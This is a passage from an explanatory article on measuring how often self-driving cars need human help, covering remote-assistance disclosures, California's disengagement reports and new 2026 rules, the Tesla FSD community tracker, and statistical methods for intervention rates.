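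Only DuPuis, for May Mobility, and McNamara, for Waymo, argued that the number itself would be misleading. According to DuPuis, May Mobility's rate changes continually as the technology improves, and the companies have no standard way to measure it, so their figures would not be comparable. Both also claimed confidentiality.

The companies almost certainly have the data. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to schedule enough staff. May Mobility keeps a database of interactions and searches it regularly to assess its agents. Motional, Tesla and Zoox told the senator that they log what their remote operators do.

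Two of the replies contained some information about requests. McNamara wrote that improvements to Waymo's software had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile over time, and that the company expected this to continue. McNamara also wrote that the car itself resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

If both statements are right, people help Waymo's cars much less often than the raw number of requests would suggest. But the first statement doesn't include when the fall in the request rate began or how large it was. The rate would fall if the cars drove better, but also if Waymo had set them to ask less readily. The second statement concerns the share of requests that a car resolves alone, and estimating how often people help also requires the request rate. If agents answer one request in ten, a car that sends a request every mile gets an answer every 10 miles,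 and a car that sends one every 100 miles gets an answer every 1,000.

"Resolved" can also mean either that the car finds a way to continue or that it waits behind the lorry until the lorry leaves. Neither needs a person, but passengers and the drivers behind would notice the wait.

Wempe wrote that unusual static obstacles, such as something left in the road, accounted for roughly 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, after improvements in lane changing and avoidance.

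This is good evidence that Motional's cars got better at driving around things, but the percentages don't establish how much less help they need overall. Suppose there were 100 interactions in a given distance in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other 10 stayed the same and obstacles shrank to 6% of the total, there would now be about 11 interactions, a fall of nearly 90%. If the total stayed at 100, obstacle cases would have dropped to 6 and all other cases would have risen from 10 to 94. Motional may also have changed where and how it drives over those four years, which would itself alter the mix of interactions.

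### Whether to publish the counts

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues for disclosure by citing the companies' safety promises and their claims of autonomy, which frequent remote help would undermine even if nobody drove the cars remotely. The office makes this argument most strongly against Tesla, whose remote operators can drive the cars.

The number of times a car could not have continued without a person would best support or refute the senator's suspicion. A request to check whether the back seat is clean does not show that the car failed to drive itself, so an argument about autonomy should not count it. No row in the invented log measures this number exactly, but the rows for changed plans and released cars together would come close.

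A count of interventions is not enough to support an argument about safety, because it includes good and bad interventions alike. *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. If the agent's answer led the car to proceed, it counts as a changed plan, just as an answer that guided a car correctly around a burst water main would.

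The companies are right that a request rate published alone would mislead people. This happened quickly to Cruise, which had not explained its terms in advance, so the first figure many people heard was described with the word "control". Publishing only that rate could also do harm, because a company that wanted a better figure could make its cars ask for help less often, including when an answer would have prevented a mistake. This is a good reason to publish several measures together, with definitions, because a drop in requests would then look suspicious if field recoveries went up. It is a much weaker reason to publish nothing.

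DuPuis's objection about comparability is valid if the aim is to rank the companies, but May Mobility could still publish its own figures every year under a fixed definition. A regulator could also set a common definition, as California has done for immobilised vehicles.

Waymo's two arguments are difficult to reconcile. McNamara wrote that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how the driving system performs, but also that the data the senator wanted would give competitors "deep insights" into Waymo's engineering progress. He had just offered the fall in requests per mile as a sign of improvement. Perhaps only a rival with its own fleet could interpret the number, in which case Waymo could publish an explanation with it.

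The number of requests also matters for reasons unrelated to how well the software drives. On the evening of the San Francisco power cut, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and agents took longer to respond while the cars waited. A city deciding how many robotaxis it can tolerate in an emergency would want to know the usual number of requests and how high it can rise.

The trade-secret claim is more convincing for detailed data than for totals. A competitor could use a breakdown by city and type of request to see where Waymo's software performs poorly, and perhaps to estimate what remote staff cost per mile. One annual figure for the whole fleet would reveal much less. Nuro's security concern makes sense for other things the senator requested, such as the design of the wireless link, but is hard to apply to a rate per mile.

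Confidential reporting to a regulator would address some of these concerns. McNamara objected to putting the data in a letter that might be published without legal protection, which does not rule out reporting it with that protection. Officials could then check the companies' claims, but this would not satisfy the senator or Cummings, who want the public to know.

### Events without a rate

Since the replies, new information about remote help has come from crash reports, each covering a single event. Tesla used to ask NHTSA to withhold parts of its reports. According to Engadget, the fuller versions that appeared in May 2026 indicate that a remote operator was driving in at least two crashes. One was the collision with the fence in July 2025. The other was in January 2026, when an operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor aboard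 and no passengers.

By November the number had apparently grown. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous commentator critical of Tesla, counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest crash reports and argued that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4.

These reports prove that Tesla's remote driving happens outside training and can go wrong. They don't show how often it happens, because a remote manoeuvre without a collision produces no crash report. The five reported drives could be most of Tesla's remote drives or a tiny fraction of them. The reports also don't establish the SAE level, which depends on the system's design.

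Federal officials may eventually ask for more. Markey has called on NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is working on legislation, according to Axios. NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017. The agency has opened a public docket on remote assistance, among other subjects, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

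## Takeovers by a driver in the car and how California counted them

Takeovers by people inside the car have a much longer public record than remote help does. From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing automated vehicles on its roads to report their annual number of *disengagements*, and the press often ranked companies by that number. The state has now replaced that count with several narrower ones.

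### What a company had to report

According to The Robot Report, a disengagement occurred when the technology failed or when the test driver took immediate control. For example, a car disengaged if its lidar cut out and the system handed back control, or if the driver grabbed the wheel because the car was drifting towards a parked van and the software did not appear to have detected the problem. Each company reported its total disengagements for the year, their locations and circumstances, and the miles it had driven in autonomous mode.

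California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes a disengagement as a case where the safety driver took control because of a "technology failure or other concern". Takeovers for unrelated reasons, such as the end of the driver's shift, clearly didn't belong in the report. A remote assistant's answer would not count either, since the ADS keeps driving after it.

Takeovers that may not have been necessary are harder to classify. A driver might take the wheel because the car is hesitating at a junction and holding up traffic, or because a cyclist is wobbling and the driver is unsure how the software will respond. According to The Robot Report, each company had to determine for itself what counted as a disengagement.

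The total also depended on what companies told their drivers. According to an early article on Robohub, a robotics news site, safety drivers are typically told to disengage if they have any doubts. This is sensible on a public road, but drivers and companies differ in what they treat as a doubt. Two companies with identical software could report very different totals if one company's drivers were more nervous.

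### The last annual report

The last set of reports covers December 2024 to November 2025, when vehicles with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in California. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, compiled these figures for three of the companies from their DMV filings.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | Better |
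| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | Better |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | Worse |

When the California DMV released the disengagement reports, it stated that they are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". At face value, Zoox's cars went three times as far between disengagements as Waymo's, and Waymo's went 30 times as far as Nuro's. Consumer Watchdog took the Nuro figure as a bad sign for the robotaxi that Uber, Lucid and Nuro planned to launch in San Francisco, and it may be right.

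Waymo's history shows how misleading disengagement figures can be. For 2020, the company reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles, or about one every 30,000 miles. By 2025 it was carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, yet its figure had dropped to 19,234 miles per disengagement. The software is very unlikely to have become a third worse in that time.

A better explanation is that the reports covered only testing. California issues a separate deployment permit for commercial service, and companies did not have to report disengagements for miles driven under it. When Waymo moved its most dependable driving into commercial service, those miles left the calculation. The remaining test miles presumably involved more new software or unfamiliar streets, conditions in which takeovers are more common. The 3.3 million test miles were also a small part of Waymo's driving.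 By early 2026, its whole fleet, across several states, was driving more than that in a week.

Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area is missing from the reports for a different reason. In a February filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services, Tesla said the service uses a Level 2 system with a licensed driver behind the wheel, according to an article quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026). California's reports did not cover systems below Level 3, so the state did not count takeovers by Tesla's drivers, although it might have counted the same takeover by a Waymo test driver.

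### Other ways to change the number

Companies did not have to report to California on miles driven in other states, on private roads or in simulation, and Robohub reported that many teams did most of their testing elsewhere. A company could therefore test its least reliable software in another state and bring it to California once it had improved. The companies also drove on different mixes of roads, and busy city streets are much harder than freeways.

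Apple, which was then developing a self-driving car, averaged one mile per disengagement in 2018 and about 118 miles in 2019, when it also cut its test mileage significantly, according to Claims Journal (2020). The increase could reflect better software, easier routes or a change in which takeovers Apple reported, and the published rate doesn't distinguish between them. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic", partly because different teams report different things.

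The reports were still useful because they were the only standardised public measure of self-driving technology in the United States, as Claims Journal pointed out. They were probably most useful for following one company over several years. In 2019 Zoox drove a little over 60,000 miles, with a disengagement about every 1,700 miles. In 2025 it drove about 20 times as far and went 36 times as far between disengagements. Changes in bookkeeping or routes are unlikely to explain all of that improvement. However, Waymo's decline since 2020 shows that even comparing one company's results over time can be unreliable once it starts driving without people at the wheel.

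Public rankings also gave companies an incentive to have test drivers wait longer before taking over, because that is the easiest way to improve the figure. A test driver who waits too long may hit someone.

### Replaying a takeover in a simulator

To find out whether a takeover was necessary, a developer can simulate what the car would have done without it. Robohub reported that Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, did this for any disengagement.

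The replay starts from the car's log, which records its speed, its position and what its sensors detected. Engineers recreate the scene as it was just before the driver acted, remove the driver's input and let the driving software carry on. They then check whether the simulated car hits anything.

Suppose a test car is travelling at 11 metres per second, about 25 mph, when a cyclist rolls out of a side street 20 metres ahead and the driver brakes immediately. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 11² ÷ (2 × 6), or about 10 metres, to stop, so the software could have waited about 0.9 seconds before braking and still stopped in time. If a simulation of the software without the takeover shows it braking after half a second, the car stops more than 4 metres short of the cyclist, and the takeover did not prevent a crash. If the software brakes after 1.2 seconds, the car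 reaches the cyclist's path at about 14 mph, and the takeover may have saved the cyclist's life.

This result depends on what the simulated cyclist does. The real cyclist saw a car braking hard and may have kept going for that reason. The same cyclist might have stopped or swerved if the car had kept coming. Engineers can make the simulated cyclist repeat the recorded movements, which ignores this possibility. They can also use a model of how cyclists react, but then the result depends on how accurate that model is.

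The simulated car also soon reaches places the real one never went, because the real one was braking. The simulator has to estimate what the cameras and lidar would have detected from there. The estimates get less reliable the longer the replay runs, so the method should work better for a crash that was one second away than for one ten seconds away.

Even an accurate replay reveals only the failures that engineers check for. If they check only for collisions, a car passes even if it would have run a red light at an empty junction or sat in a traffic lane for twenty minutes. A company that counted only takeovers that led to a crash in simulation would report a much lower number, and outsiders would have to trust its simulator.

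California's new rules don't allow companies to filter their reports this way. When a test driver takes over because of a system failure, the company must report the failure "irrespective of the results of simulations". Developers can still use replay to decide what to fix, which is probably a better use for it than filtering reports.

### What replaced the disengagement report

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that replace the annual count of disengagements with monthly or quarterly reports on several kinds of events.

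The *system failure* is the closest successor to the disengagement. California DMV's testing rules require a company to report each time a test driver took over in response to a malfunction that prevented the ADS from driving reliably. The report gives the time and place and explains the cause in terms a non-technical person can understand.

Companies will still have to judge for themselves which takeovers to report under this category. It sounds narrower than the old one, since it is debatable whether anything has malfunctioned when a driver takes over because the software chose too small a gap in traffic. But the definition also includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and the permitted causes include the actions of other road users, which are hardly malfunctions of the car.

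A *vehicle immobilisation* occurs when a driverless car gets stuck in an active traffic lane. The company must report how many minutes the car stood there, what the company tried before someone moved it by hand, and who or what cleared the lane. It must also report whether the car was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle, and whether several of its cars were stuck at the same time within 50 metres of each other.

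The *braking event* is the only new measure that uses a numerical threshold. The ADS must have slowed the car by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. The report must also identify the object that triggered the braking. One option is "no recognized object", which would cover a car that brakes for a shadow.

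A company can't easily dispute whether a car braked at that rate, so this count should be more consistent than one based on a driver's doubts. But it includes hard braking that was the right response, such as when a child runs into the road, and it misses cases where a car should have braked but didn't. The speed limit condition also excludes many of the city streets where robotaxis operate.

Companies must also report the miles each vehicle drives in autonomous mode, including miles driven in commercial service. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the rules for deployment, which the table below combines with the testing rules.

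| Measure | Testing with a test driver | Driverless testing | Level 3 deployment | Level 4 or 5 deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after system failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly | No |
| Vehicle immobilisations | No | Monthly | No | Quarterly |
| Hard braking by the ADS | Monthly | Monthly | With the permit application | With the permit application |
| Miles in autonomous mode | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly | Quarterly |
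| Remote assistance sessions | No | No | No | No |

The biggest improvement, shown in the last column, is that Waymo's commercial service, which did not have to file disengagement reports with the state, must now report its miles and immobilisations. Dividing the miles by the immobilisations gives the average distance the cars drive per immobilisation.

No measure of human intervention covers both testing with a driver and operating without one. A company reports takeovers after system failures while a test driver is in the seat, then reports stranded cars, or immobilisations, once it removes the driver. If a car fails in a quiet car park with a test driver aboard, the company might report a system failure. It would not report an immobilisation if the same failure happened in an empty car, because the car would not be in an active traffic lane. A drop from 50 system failures to 5 immobilisations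 therefore does not show a tenfold improvement.

None of the measures counts remote assistance. A company's cars could request remote help thousands of times a day, and the company could still report zero if nobody had to retrieve or drive any of them. An immobilisation report mentions remote assistance only as something the company tried before someone moved the car, or as the way the car left the lane, which the form describes as "moved by command issued by the remote assistant".

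That option is hard to reconcile with the definition of an immobilisation. If a remote assistant's command gets the car out of the lane, it isn't clear that anyone had to retrieve or drive it. A company using a tool like Waymo's 2 mph prompt could report the stop as an immobilisation because the form has a box for it, or leave it out because of the definition. The DMV may need to settle this before anyone compares companies' totals.

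The state will learn something about remote assistance from each company's *safety case*, a structured argument that its vehicles are safe, which the company must file to get a permit. For driverless cars, this must describe what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delay on the wireless link. But a company can describe all of this without disclosing how many requests its cars send, and it can ask the DMV to keep confidential business information out of public copies.

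The testing reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, or late August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day they were adopted. The rules may not last in this form. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech reports that the California Teamsters, a union, have vowed legal action and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn the rules.

### Tesla owners' own count

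Neither the old rules nor the new ones cover systems that need constant supervision, so there is no official count of takeovers from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is probably the system that people take over from most often. Owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with this Level 2 system, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety data the company prepared for European regulators.

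Electrek (2025) reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's FSD programme, had set a goal for driving without supervision. The system would have to go as far between critical interventions as a human driver goes between collisions, which Tesla puts at about 700,000 miles. Tesla mentions miles between disengagements in its updates, so it must be tracking them, but it had never shared the data as of Electrek's report.

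Outsiders rely instead on the FSD Community Tracker, a website that a Canadian Tesla driver helped build. According to Fortune (2025), volunteers log problems on the car's screen during a drive and upload them later. The site recognises the top contributors every week, which makes logging a friendly competition. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has cited the tracker as proof of progress.

The tracker's main figure is the number of miles per critical disengagement. As of June 2026 it stood at about 1,950 for version 14 of FSD, according to Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*. The well-documented releases that Roth picked out from earlier versions had much lower figures:

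| FSD release | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14 | 1,950 |

FSD has almost certainly improved a great deal, but the last two rows show that the size of the improvement is uncertain. Version 14 is 2.7 times better than release 13.2.9 judging by its best-documented release, or 4.9 times better judging by all its releases together.

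#### The collapse that probably wasn't

The apparent disaster in Roth's title is a sharp drop in city miles per critical disengagement. The first release of version 14 reached about 9,300, but the figure fell when about 1.5 million cars received the next release with a free trial.

One possible explanation was that inexperienced drivers had joined the tracker and were taking over more often. Roth tested this by excluding everyone who had logged fewer than 50 miles, but the share of drives without a critical disengagement changed by at most half a percentage point. Another possible explanation was that the software had got worse. Of the 17 volunteers with usable records for both versions 13 and 14, 12 did as well or better on version 14, which is some evidence against a decline, though the sample is small.

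Roth concluded that the high figure had been unreliable from the start, because it came from a small number of early drives. If testers log one critical disengagement in 9,300 miles, a second one the next day cuts the figure in half. Electrek reported that version 13's highway figure had also fallen, from 723 to 624 miles, as logged miles nearly doubled. The tracker's figure for any new release is best ignored until people have driven it for a while.

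Roth also found that 76% of the individual records for version 14 contain no critical disengagement, and took this as a sign of how reliable the software had become. It could also mean that many of those drivers hadn't driven far.

#### What makes a takeover critical

An older copy of the FSD Community Tracker defines a critical disengagement as one that involves a safety issue, such as avoiding an accident, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Disengagements for a wrong lane or a discourteous merge are non-critical. The tracker counts a light tap on the accelerator to hurry the car along as an intervention rather than a disengagement.

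Under these definitions, the driver has the hardest job, deciding whether the car was about to do something unsafe. A developer with a simulator can try to work out what the car would have done in the next few seconds, but an owner has to guess.

People who see the same event can also disagree about the label. In April 2026 a reviewer for Teslarati, a site that covers Tesla, took over when FSD's navigation called for an illegal turn across several lanes. The reviewer labelled the takeover critical because a police officer would have written a ticket, but some readers objected. The tracker's definition includes an "unsafe action" but doesn't specify whether an illegal turn is unsafe when the road is clear. If enough volunteers classified such cases differently, the miles per critical disengagement could change a lot with no change to the software.

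#### Who keeps the log

The people who log their drives are not typical owners. Roth describes them as experienced, motivated FSD users in North America. They may switch the system off before places where they know it struggles, which would keep some problems out of the log. But people who enjoy testing software may also seek out difficult junctions. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

All owners also choose when to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide collision comparisons do not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and that these conditions may influence when people switch the system on. The same problem applies to takeovers. If owners drive themselves whenever it snows, the tracker contains few takeovers in snow.

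Tesla now gives owners a reason not to take over, because the car counts the miles they have driven on FSD without a manual disengagement. In August 2026, InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* reported on the first driver to show a 25,000-mile streak in public. At the tracker's average rate, a driver would expect about 13 critical disengagements over that distance, plus many minor ones.

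The driver, David Moss, may have had easier roads or newer software than most. But in a video Moss posted, the car drives over a huge pothole and then past a do-not-enter sign to reach its parking place. Another owner might well have taken over at the sign and logged a critical disengagement. InsideEVs also describes drivers who protect their streaks with workarounds such as pressing the park button, reportedly even at highway speed, so that the car brakes and lets them take control. A count of manual takeovers could miss these events, even though the driver decided the car needed to stop.

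A test driver told to disengage at the first doubt and an owner trying to preserve a streak would therefore produce very different numbers with the same software. Roth nonetheless compares the tracker's 1,950 miles with the roughly 30,000 city miles between disengagements that, by Roth's account, Waymo had reached when it removed its drivers. After adjusting for highway driving, Roth estimates that Tesla has to improve about 25-fold and projects that it will do so around 2031. There is little reason to think that Tesla owners judge what is "critical" by the same standard Waymo used to decide what it had to report, as the projection assumes.

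Tesla's 700,000-mile goal counts every critical intervention as a collision that the driver prevented. By that standard, version 14 needs to become about 360 times better. The real gap is probably smaller, because many of these situations would not have ended in a crash even if the driver had not intervened.

Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles on FSD. Roth divides this by 1,950 miles per critical disengagement to get about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash. This ratio doesn't show what share of those takeovers prevented a major crash, because Tesla's figure comes from supervised cars and so includes only the crashes that the supervisors failed to prevent. Finding out how many they did prevent would require replaying the takeovers, and the volunteers' labels don't contain enough information for that.

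## Turning a count into a rate per mile

Once a company has decided which events count as interventions, it calculates the rate by dividing the number of interventions by the miles driven. A fleet whose cars needed help 12 times in 60,000 miles had 0.2 interventions per 1,000 miles, or one every 5,000 miles.

Calculating a rate per mile requires both a count and a mileage, and outsiders often have only the count. US crash reports cover every company that runs automated cars, but only some of those companies publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, but this method cannot produce a crash rate.

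### How much of a rate is luck

If the same fleet drove another 60,000 miles on the same streets with the same software, it might need help 9 times or 16, because it is partly luck whether a van is blocking a lane when a car comes by. The standard model for this kind of luck is the *Poisson distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ events, the probability of exactly *k* events is

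P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. Even with a true average of 12, the probability of exactly 12 events is only about 11%.

In practice the company knows the count but not the true average, so it has to work backwards. Akaishi, Ishii and colleagues (2022), in *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval*, explain how to do this for relapses of neurological diseases, with years of follow-up in place of miles. For 12 interventions, the steps are:

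1. Lower the average until there is only a 2.5% chance of 12 or more events. This happens at 6.2.
2. Raise the average until there is only a 2.5% chance of 12 or fewer events. This happens at 20.96.
3. Divide 60,000 miles by each of these averages.

The result is a *95% confidence interval* from one intervention per 2,900 miles to one per 9,700. If the Poisson model is right, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. A rival that reports one intervention per 7,000 miles from a similar amount of driving may therefore be no better.

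More events narrow the range. Akaishi and colleagues compare 10 relapses in 20 patient-years with 50 relapses in 100. Both give 0.5 relapses a year, but the interval is 0.24 to 0.92 for the smaller group and 0.37 to 0.66 for the larger one. A shortcut for estimating the range is to take the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. For 12 events in 60,000 miles, this gives one event per 3,200 miles to one per 11,500. Both ends overstate the miles between events, so the shortcut is best kept for counts above about 30.

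Luck may explain part of the apparent decline in Waymo's miles per disengagement in California's reports, in addition to Waymo moving its most dependable driving into commercial service. For 2020, the exact method gives a range of one disengagement per 19,000 to 46,000 miles, based on 21 disengagements in roughly 600,000 miles. This overlaps with the 2025 range of one per 16,600 to 22,400 miles, based on 174 disengagements in 3.3 million miles.

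Zoox's 20 disengagements in 2025 give a confidence interval of one per 39,000 to one per 99,000 miles, well outside Waymo's. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two companies that year. Different streets or instructions to test drivers still could, because a confidence interval accounts only for chance.

### When there are no events

A fleet that drives 60,000 miles without an intervention has a measured rate of zero, but its true rate is probably higher. In the Poisson model, a fleet that averages λ interventions over that distance has a probability of e^(−λ) of recording none, which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that its cars average no more than about three interventions per 60,000 miles, or one per 20,000.

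This is the *rule of three*, which sets the upper limit on the rate at 3 ÷ *n* when no events occur in *n* miles. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The drug-safety article *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. Likewise, 300 miles without help shows only that the rate is below one per 100 miles, not that the car needs help that often.

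The rule also applies only to events that could have happened. Waymo says it has nobody who can drive its cars remotely, so another million miles without remote driving would not be evidence about how well the cars drive.

### Miles, hours and trips

Miles are the usual denominator, but they make slower services look worse. Suppose a city service averages 10 mph, a highway service averages 50 mph, and the cars in both need help once every five hours. The city cars need help every 50 miles and the highway cars every 250 miles, so the city service's rate per mile is five times higher even though the hourly rates are the same.

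Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, measured intervention rates by distance and by time for a small electric vehicle that delivered mail on a San Diego university campus. It drove itself for 89.9 km over 6.9 hours, and its safety driver intervened on average every 380 metres, or every 106 seconds. From summer to autumn, as students returned and the paths got busier, the distance between interventions fell by 32% but the time between them fell by only 26%, because the vehicle also drove more slowly in autumn.

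The share of time under human control, the kind of figure Cruise gave, is yet another measure. In the same data, each intervention lasted 12.5 seconds and covered 23 metres on average, so the safety driver was in control for about 10% of the time but less than 6% of the distance. A remote service could also reduce its share of time by answering requests faster, even if its cars made them just as often.

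Time-based measures give a lot of weight to cars that are standing still. *VLADriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, takes ten measurements a second, so in an average over time, a ten-second wait at a red light would count five times as much as two seconds of cruising. It therefore averages by metre of road. This suits judging how software handles a route, but an operations manager scheduling staff needs to know how many requests arrive per hour.

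Trips are the easiest unit for passengers to understand. Waymo's figures of over 4 million miles and 400,000 rides a week work out to roughly 10 miles per ride, including any miles driven empty between passengers. If its cars needed help every 50 miles, that would be about one intervention per five rides. A truck on a 200-mile route with the same rate per trip would go 1,000 miles between interventions. Senator Markey's letters let companies answer per mile or per trip, so he would have needed their average trip lengths to compare the answers.

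The former Waymo operator cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey gave another kind of rate, about 30 interventions per operator per day. That is one intervention per 100 miles if the cars the operator covered drove a combined 3,000 miles a day, or one per 1,000 miles if they drove 30,000.

### How the mix of roads can reverse a ranking

Cars usually need less help on highways, which have no junctions or pedestrians, so a company can improve its overall rate simply by driving more highway miles. The effect can be large enough to make the better of two systems look much worse. In this invented example, System A beats System B on both kinds of road:

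| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per intervention, city | 500 | 400 |
| Miles per intervention, highway | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of miles in the city | 90% | 10% |
| Interventions in 10,000 miles | 18 + 0.1 = 18.1 | 2.5 + 1.125 = 3.625 |
| Miles per intervention, overall | 552 | 2,759 |

B appears five times better only because it drives mostly where either system would rarely need help. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

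The remedy is to calculate a separate rate for each type of road and then apply the same mix of roads to both systems. If each drove 5,000 city miles and 5,000 highway miles, A would need help 10.5 times, or once every 952 miles, and B 13.1 times, or once every 762 miles. A needs help 20% less often than B on each type of road, so its overall rate will be 20% lower for any mix applied to both.

Even after weighting, the ranking can depend on the mix of roads chosen. If B went 20,000 highway miles between interventions, A would still be ahead with an even mix, but B would be ahead if both drove 95% of their miles on highways. A fair comparison would then require specifying the service the systems are meant to provide.

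It also cannot make up for missing data. In 10,000 miles, A drives only 1,000 on highways and will probably have no interventions there. By the rule of three, that would show only that its highway rate is below one per 333 miles. An even mix would give this very uncertain figure half the weight.

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) applied this kind of correction to real crash figures. According to Tesla's quarterly reports from 2018 to 2021, cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, averaged 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven by hand with active safety features. But a study of a small group of cars, mostly Teslas, found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, mainly freeways, compared with 30% of the miles driven by hand.

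Tesla did not publish separate rates for freeways and other roads, so Goodall estimated them. A large study of American drivers had found about twice as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. Applying that ratio to Tesla's figures for early 2021, which implied 23.9 Autopilot crashes per 100 million miles, gives about 22 on freeways and 45 elsewhere. If 28% of Autopilot miles had been on freeways, as is ordinary for American driving, its overall rate would have been 38.6. The same adjustment barely changes the rate for Teslas driven by hand, from 48.8 to 49.5, because their share of freeway miles was already close to 28%.

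Averaged over all the quarters, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to 10%. Goodall had to assume that the two-to-one ratio was right for Teslas, and this result depends on that assumption. Companies can avoid such assumptions by recording each road type separately. A Waymo team (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) has calculated separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets as benchmarks for automated cars.

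### When one cause stops many cars

The Poisson model treats events as independent, but interventions often aren't. If a burst water main closes a street, ten robotaxis may arrive within the hour and each request remote help. The log then shows ten events, but they give little more information about how often streets close than a single event would.

*Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality* (Kegler, 2007) addresses the same problem in statistics on violent deaths, where one incident can kill several people. The solution is to count incidents and events separately. The adjustment to the interval squares the number of events in each incident, adds up the squares, and divides by the total number of events. The square root of the result is roughly how many times wider the interval should be.

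Suppose one road closure caused 6 of the 12 interventions in 60,000 miles, and the other 6 were unrelated. Squaring the number of interventions from each incident and adding the results gives 36 + 6 = 42. Dividing by the 12 interventions gives 3.5, whose square root is nearly 1.9, so the interval should be nearly 1.9 times as wide on a log scale. With Kegler's formula, which differs slightly from the exact method above, the range widens from one intervention per 2,800–8,800 miles to one per 1,700–14,400 miles. Even this wider range is rough because it rests on only seven separate incidents.

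In Kegler's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the clustering of deaths within incidents, contained the true rate only 85–90% of the time when incidents with several deaths were fairly common. Ignoring the clustering did little harm when few incidents had more than one death.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 was a much larger cluster. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area over 11 hours and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself.

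A single power cut caused many of the 1,593 stops, though Waymo attributed some to ordinary traffic, so the Poisson uncertainty of about 5% either way is far too narrow. The next power cut could cause 300 stops or 5,000. Such a day strains remote staff. It can also dominate an annual average, so it would be sensible to publish the rate both with and without it.

Clustering can also show up in monthly totals. In the Poisson model, a count's variance, which measures its spread, equals its average. Totals that vary more than this are *overdispersed*. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, checked for overdispersion in California's disengagement reports from December 2017 to November 2019, after allowing for each company's mileage and any steady trend. The variance was close to the Poisson value for Cruise and Zoox, but twice that value for Waymo and three times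 that value for Pony AI.

Allowing for the extra variation changes the conclusion about Waymo. Its disengagements per mile fell by about 2% a month, which would add up to 40% over two years, but the data are consistent with anything from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest response would have been to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI, about 7% and 14% a month, were large enough to remain clear.

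### Mixing old and new software

Companies update their driving software often, so an annual rate may describe several different systems. Pan and colleagues treat a software change as a repair, after which earlier evidence may no longer apply.

Suppose the 12 interventions came from two releases that drove 30,000 miles each, with 10 under the old release and 2 under the new one. The old release had one intervention per 3,000 miles and the new one had one per 15,000, so the combined rate of one per 5,000 describes neither. If the new release drives another 30,000 miles with 2 more interventions, the running average improves only to about one per 6,400 miles, and anyone following it would see a slow improvement instead of the sudden one that happened.

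Separating the releases leaves less data for each. Two events in 30,000 miles give a range of one per 4,200 to one per 124,000 miles, which is nearly useless as an estimate of the new rate. Comparing the releases is more informative. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen only about 4% of the time, so the new release is probably better, though it isn't clear by how much. The best compromise is to publish counts and miles for every release, because readers can calculate totals from them but not the reverse.

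### How many miles a rare event needs

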